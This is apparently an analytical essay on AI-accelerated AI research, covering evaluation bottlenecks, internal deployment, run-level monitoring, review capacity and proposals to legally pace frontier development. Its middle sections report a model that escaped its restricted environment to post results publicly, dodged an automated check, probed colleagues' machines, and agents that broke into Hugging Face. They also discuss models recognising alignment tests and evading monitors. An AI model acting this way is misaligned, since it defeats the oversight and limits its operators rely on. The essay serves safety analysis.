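Evaluators also have to start building new tests early. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) explains that METR was already building longer tasks because frontier models could complete many of the old ones, most of which took people eight hours or less. The next suite, TH2, didn't appear until 20 November 2026. For more than six months after the May warning, METR had no published suite that could reliably measure the 50 percent horizons of the best models. At the trend rate, those horizons would have grown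 about 3.5-fold in that time.

Marcus objects that the old suite wasn't exhausted, because models still had plenty of room to improve at 80 percent success. That was true in May, but if Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was four hours, it was only two doublings, or about seven months, from the same 16-hour limit. The 80 percent horizon is also useful to someone deciding whether to delegate a task, but a safety assessor needs to know what a model might manage even occasionally, because a model that succeeds at something dangerous half the time, or even one time in ten, is a problem if it can try repeatedly.

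As tasks get longer, timing how long people take to do them becomes the main obstacle. A suite needs tasks of about 160 hours to stay useful for a year after models reach a 16-hour horizon. Lee estimates that one attempt at such a task costs $8,000 or more. To last two years, the suite would need tasks of around 1,600 hours, each of which would cost $80,000 per attempt and take one person 40 working weeks. Horizons would grow almost sixfold in that time. Once a task takes more than about 630 hours of human work, the horizon doubles before one tester can finish it.

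The cost rises further because testers often fail the longest tasks, so one usable timing could easily require two or more attempts. Asking experts to estimate the times costs far less but is less reliable.

Even ordinary question sets have become expensive. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around a hundred thousand dollars to make, which shocked many academics in 2024, according to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. The post argues that useful benchmarks keep getting more expensive because each one has to be harder than the last.

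Running the finished tasks also takes longer than one might expect. METR first gets access to the model, chooses agent software for it and fixes faults using a small set of practice tasks. It then launches about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart. Longer tasks slow down most of these steps. An agent that works five times as fast as a person needs 32 hours for a task that takes a person 160 hours, so a crash near the end wastes more than a day. Reviewers also have much longer records to read.

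Some tests are also losing their value because models can recognize them. In a note published on 16 November 2026, Uzay Girit and two co-authors at METR compared 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, with 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a good result doesn't show how it will behave in real use. The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but that takes more effort, and testers already have too little time.

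### Models at work before their release

Many outside tests are tied to a model's public release, but a developer can start using the model months earlier, a practice known as internal deployment. During that time, staff may give it access to code, computing power and other parts of the company's systems.

The set of models METR was assessing at Anthropic changed during its review, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to The Indian Express, the unreleased Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR could take the newer models into account only because Anthropic kept supplying data. A reviewer who had received one set of files in August would have missed Model 4, and possibly Model 3 too.

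The three dates are roughly five weeks apart on average. That is enough time for a time-horizon evaluation of one or two weeks, but not for an 11-week review. Three finished training runs don't necessarily mean three generations, since nobody outside the company knows how much each model contributed to the next. The gaps still lend some support to Rodriguez's argument that each round of AI-assisted development leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build its successor. Under Anthropic's new rule, a model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before it helps with most research on later models, which is about enough time for one METR evaluation.

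Internal use is less risky than a public release in some ways. Fewer people have access, and the developer can record what they do and withdraw the model at once. But staff give agents wider permissions than a customer could. A fault can also spread into the next model before anyone outside the company has examined either one, and a test at release comes too late to prevent this.

Testing before internal use would help, but it wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős, and OpenAI was letting some staff use it under supervision. The model then behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and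 later restored limited use.

OpenAI presents this as evidence for gradual deployment, because the limited trial exposed problems that no fixed set of tests would have found. This is fair when the failures are small enough to correct. But the company found out how the model behaved by putting it to work, and if a model's first failure did serious damage, there would be no chance to learn from the mistake.

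### Checking a whole run instead of each step

One of the failures occurred while the model was working on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which contestants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a substantial improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment and then published the result. Earlier models had given up when they couldn't post their results.

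OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. One tester or group of testers was running Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, and that model also built on the leaked idea. An unauthorized action by one company's model therefore affected a test of another company's model, in a contest that researchers use to track AI progress.

In a different run, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated check stopped it, the model continued in a way that avoided the check and stated that this was its purpose. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess where a sequence of actions is leading as well as whether each action is allowed.

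Controls on single actions are weaker against a model that keeps trying. If a control stops 99 percent of forbidden attempts, a model that makes 200 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. A good control will keep stopping the same approach, but an agent can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

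Stricter checks on every action can also produce more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one action in a thousand, a run of 5,000 actions produces five false alarms on average. An employee with several agents running may start approving flagged actions without reading the alerts. A monitor that reviews the whole run can tell from context whether a strange command is part of a suspicious pattern or an ordinary repair.

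OpenAI's new monitor reviews a run as it happens and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, because it had found that models got worse at this as a run went on. To test the safeguards, it replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

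The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI published no detection rate and judged the severity itself. It also used the kinds of failure that had guided the design of the safeguards, so the replay can't show whether the monitor would notice a new kind. In one miss that OpenAI lists, the model had no good reason to connect to other machines assigned to its user, or to try, as it also did without success, to connect to other employees' machines. A reviewer would probably want to know about that, even if its severity was low. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the company's controls as a whole still had serious gaps.

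Developers who monitor the whole run still need to check single actions, because the agent may already have published or deleted a file by the time a pattern is clear. In September, METR described a monitor that can block individual actions during METR's own evaluations, along with the evidence that it works and the gaps that remain. A developer probably needs both to block steps that can't be undone and to review the whole run for intentions that no single step reveals.

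It is uncertain how well monitors will work against stronger models. In August 2025, METR found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitoring. Two months later, it reported that small models could learn to evade larger monitors in question-and-answer tests, although they were easier to catch when the hidden task was hard. All of those models are now old. Monitors also rely on the reasoning that models write out, and this reasoning becomes less informative if models learn to control what they write.

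A developer that finishes a new model every few weeks also has to keep checking that its monitor still works. If the monitor is an AI model, it may be weaker than the model it monitors. The developer could avoid this by using the newest model as the monitor, but then both could have the same undetected faults.

### How much human reviewers can read

When a monitor pauses a run, a person still has to look at it. People also review the code that agents produce, and the volume of that code has grown much faster than the number of reviewers. If reviewing took each engineer an hour a day before Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, reviewing just as carefully would now take eight hours a day.

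In Anthropic's trial on old code changes, Claude's checks caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed. Suppose code volume rises eightfold, the error rate stays the same, and people manage to review as carefully as before. If Claude catches a third of the bugs they miss, about 5.3 times as many will still get through as before. To keep the number at its old level, Claude would have to catch seven out of every eight bugs that people miss.

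The assumptions are crude. Much of the new code may be unimportant, and the share of bugs that Claude catches has probably changed since the trial. But the calculation shows why the number of undetected bugs can grow even with a useful AI reviewer. A company also can't judge its review process by how many bugs the reviewer finds, because that number would rise with the amount of code even if the reviewer never improved.

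Reading what the agents did is even harder. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for about 46 hours per researcher per calendar day. A researcher who read only a tenth of this, at the speed the agents worked, would spend more than four and a half hours a day on it. People will therefore leave most of the record unread and have to rely on software to select what they see.

METR already relies on software in this way to flag possible cheating in its evaluations. This saves a great deal of time, but its reliability depends on what the software misses. People can check for missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, which works well for common faults and poorly for rare ones. If one run in 10,000 contains a serious violation that the software misses, a reviewer would have to read about 7,000 unflagged runs for an even chance of finding one.

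Reviewers could also focus on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as changes to a company's security systems or to the training of its next model. They would miss many ordinary mistakes, which may be acceptable if other tests catch them later. They would also miss harm that builds up through many small changes, none of which seems important enough for a person to read.

### Can AI speed up safety research equally?

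Faster progress would be less worrying if AI helped safety researchers as much as it helps researchers who make models more capable. There is some evidence that it can. In Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Claude-powered agents far outperformed two human researchers. The agents cost about $22.50 per hour of running time, less than half of what METR pays a contractor, so a company could afford to run many such projects at once.

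A program could calculate the score in that experiment, but much safety research has no such score. One example is designing new evaluations, which testers need more of. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed ones useful.

AI may therefore speed up running tests more than inventing them. OpenAI's agents, for example, did much better at monitoring training runs than at building environments for training and evaluation. An assessor with good agents could repair broken infrastructure and search thousands of runs for cheating much faster. The assessor would still need people to decide what a dangerous ability looks like and whether a task measures it.

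Scores can mislead more easily in safety research than in capabilities research. When a method for making models more capable doesn't work, the next benchmark usually shows it, but a method for making models safer can appear to work because the model has learned to recognize the test. This is a practical concern because METR found that models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from ability tests. Agents that search thousands of methods for the best alignment score might select the one that best teaches a model to pass the test.

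Safety research can fall behind capability research if less of its work is checkable. Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest, and that 80 percent of capability research is checkable but only 40 percent of safety research is. By Amdahl's law, capability research would then go 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast. Safety research would need about 2.3 times as many people to keep up. The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows why equal access to AI might not produce equal progress.

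Companies can compensate by assigning more people to safety. From January to September 2026, OpenAI recorded a 77 percent increase in the working weeks its staff devoted to safety and alignment, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came partly from new employees and partly from researchers who moved from other work. OpenAI's figures don't show how many useful safety results the extra work produced. The company also reports that growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company. Moving existing researchers allowed OpenAI to respond within months, but much of the extra effort came only after the incident.

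## What could give overseers more time or better information?

By December 2026 outsiders knew more about AI research inside Anthropic than ever before, but they had gained hardly any time to act on what they knew. Six METR employees were working inside the company. Anthropic had voluntarily delayed its next model by at least six weeks, but it could end the delay when it chose. The American and European laws in force require safety plans and incident reports, but none limits how quickly a company may use AI to improve AI.

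### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. He cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

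Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. METR's six evaluators have company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

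CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, in bargaining over the terms of access, had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since every evaluator is another route by which secrets could leak. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

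Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow long-established procedures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, or 5,000 per evaluator, so six people can't read all of the agents' work. But the evaluators can ask an engineer which records matter and then look at them, which a reviewer given only selected files can't do.

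The evaluators' independence is another weak point, because the companies choose them. The blogger thezvi also argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have granted less than the promised "employee-like" access, because protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying.

### What a redaction leaves unchecked

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is much better than a veto, because readers at least know something is missing. But for the November assessment of Anthropic's pace, the company had a much broader right to redact, and it cut most of the key evidence.

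Suppose an evaluator has ten indicators. Five suggest that progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, five suggest 2.5 times, and the evaluator concludes that the pace has roughly doubled. That conclusion looks exaggerated if the company redacts the five high indicators, and cautious if it redacts the five low ones. The reader can't tell which has happened, or recalculate the result with different weights. If the company redacts different indicators the following year, outsiders can't compare the two reports.

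Someone familiar with such negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Redactions therefore tend to remove the strongest evidence first, even when the company isn't hiding bad news.

METR can criticize a redaction, but that helps only a little because METR can't reveal the number that would prove its point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* dealt with a milder case. Its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February risk report and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. Readers could at least see which conclusions they had to take on trust.

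thezvi wants Congress to read the full November report, and supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature, so this needs less political agreement than a law. Committee staff could read the report in private, but few of them could judge it without expert help, and a leak would give competitors the details Anthropic wanted to protect. In November this was a suggestion by commentators, not a formal request. A regulator that could read everything under a duty of secrecy would be a more lasting solution.

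### Compulsory figures and protected staff

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track indicators of recursive self-improvement and report them publicly. It already publishes some of its own, such as how often agents finish research tasks without help. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reports. Under the proposed rules, a loss of human oversight would also trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Each government would decide whether to write the standards into law. OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system or compulsory approval before release, so a regulator would learn from them that research was accelerating but would not gain the power to intervene.

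Such reports help only if companies count the same things, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't yet do. A reporting law could standardize a few measures, such as how a company's research computing is divided between experiments and agents. It could also require companies to list the unreleased models they use and the date each began helping with research. That list would be easy to produce and much harder to distort than an estimate of productivity.

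Companies could still comply in form only. thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own safety policy.

Employees can reveal what official figures leave out if they won't lose their jobs for it. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. But this protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may exclude a pretraining researcher who thinks the company understates its pace. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law that would cover employees and contractors more broadly. Compulsory indicators would make whistleblower protection more useful,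 because a company that published a false figure would then be breaking the law.

### From a letter to a legal speed limit

More information is of limited use if the next model is finished before overseers have absorbed it. An open letter by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", therefore asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of ability are developed in a country or worldwide. The group's own plan begins with an international agreement, but the group suggests that starting with American regulation may be more realistic.

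In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He calls for embedded evaluators, then coordination among democratic countries, then agreement with authoritarian ones.

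In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements, which Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarizes. Companies would assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Models could not pass certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety. The fifth element is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days and says the period may grow. Anthropic's own rule is only 14 days, a gap that The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes to pressure from investors and competitors.

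A waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
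| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule that each model must wait before it can work on its successor hardly slows progress while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, but slows it much more if progress becomes explosive. This fits Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule also limits a chain of self-improvement to four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

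Critics who want stronger measures therefore have a point. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time could give official approval to unsafe development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

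### Limits on research computing and conditional pauses

A cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research would slow that research directly. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and computing, halving research computing would slow progress to about 73 percent of its old rate. AI could offset this by making researchers about 1.8 times as productive. The cap would be much more effective if labour is a poor substitute for computing. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the two inputs equally important at the start, even unlimited AI labour could only restore the old pace.

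The effect of a cap thus depends on the same unknown elasticity as the argument about an intelligence explosion. A cap would also restrict safety experiments unless the law exempted them, and an exemption would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Amodei's five principles don't include such a cap.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each developer work out how fast it could safely advance with its current procedures and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it would leave the developer behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception makes the promise easier to accept, but a developer under pressure will be tempted to conclude that its rivals are less cautious.

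In another kind of conditional pause, each company agrees to stop once the others do. Companies can make this promise early because it requires nothing of them until everyone joins. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours continued development with a coordinated slowdown when safety requires one. Neither kind of promise is much use unless companies can check on one another.

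### Why one company's pause may achieve little

If the leading company pauses for a time *d* and is ahead of its closest rival by *L*, the most advanced AI in the world is delayed by at most

the smaller of *d* and *L*

When the leading company pauses, it delays the frontier by the length of its pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. A company with a three-month lead that pauses for a year delays the frontier by only three months, because a competitor then overtakes it. A pause by a company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay the frontier. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months. A joint American pause could therefore delay the frontier by up to a year, several times longer than a pause by any one company could.

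The formula assumes that rivals keep their old pace. They may slow down if they depend on copying the leader, or speed up if they see a chance to overtake it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that pauses alone can still benefit. Anthropic moved staff to security and says it fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems, although it is hard to judge what that achieved without knowing how serious the issues were.

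Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, presumably one reason Amodei says that some kinds of coordination need government support. They would also need to verify the agreement. To check a waiting period, an evaluator must know when a model finished training, who used it and for what. Anthropic exempts safety and security work, yet code that speeds up a safety experiment usually speeds up other experiments too. Someone also has to decide which models "advance the frontier", and whether an unfinished version counts.

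Checking a cap on computing is harder. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from its electricity supply, but not what it is used for, because the same chips can run an experiment, a large training run or a customer's request. Inspectors would need the company's records of every job and a way to confirm that the records are complete, such as comparing them with the number of chips and their power use. A company could still hide work in a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

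American evaluators could do much of this in American companies, but nobody has comparable access in China. The two countries have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but it can't show whether a laboratory has stopped training. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. This protects the American lead that a pause would use up, but it gives China a reason to distrust the offer.

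### The case against slowing

President Donald Trump rejected the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On this view, slowing down America would give China a decisive advantage. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Trump's argument is strong against a long halt by American companies alone, but weaker against a waiting period. Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and makes research 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor did. A 90-day wait would add 15 days to each generation and set American companies back about seven weeks a year. Even if Chinese developers ignored the rule and kept the old pace, a six-month lead would last more than three years. The lead would run out sooner if each model brought a larger gain, but the danger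 of losing control would also be greatest then.

According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the September plan, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. In 2025, before the essay, Huang had accused Amodei of believing that AI was so dangerous that only a few companies should build it, and argued that developing it in the open was safer. He also called American export controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang has a commercial interest in opposing these controls, since they restrict the chips Nvidia sells, but his worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on that interest.

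Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect the incumbents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the incumbents, but concludes that government should regulate them instead of letting them set their own pace. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed to slow down.

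Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but expected companies to continue their research and withhold new capabilities from the public. That would widen the gap between internal and public models, leaving overseers worse off in one respect.

Slowing down also has a downside for safety. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI, so any rule that restricts AI research tools has to allow this work. But OpenAI also says "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

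### Which rules reach research inside the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to giving overseers better information. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as New York's RAISE Act, according to Lawfare. These companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries, and the law doesn't require a company to measure how much AI speeds up its research.

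New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's approach, but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days. Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028. Anthropic supported all three state measures, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but Amodei now considers transparency insufficient and wants compulsory outside tests that cover automated research.

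The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly once a company puts them on the market, and largely exempts earlier research and testing. Providers of the most powerful models must also address serious risks that arise from development. A voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the things they should consider. A model that only a company's researchers use could still be exempt from most of these duties, although it is unclear whether this applies when the model is essential to a service the company sells.

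The White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. These controls could cover internal research, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

A yearly audit can miss several models. An auditor who visited Anthropic in June 2026 would have missed all three models that the company finished training by October, and by the following June all three could have helped build their successors. A duty that begins at release never applies to a model that the company keeps for itself. Events inside the company, such as the start of training or a model's first use in research, would be better triggers. Amodei's proposed risk assessments use such triggers.

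Congress would have to pass the proposal first. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes a law as more likely under the new Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. Anthropic's record is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says that the only federal bill the company had backed, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws and let the government block models only to prevent imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.
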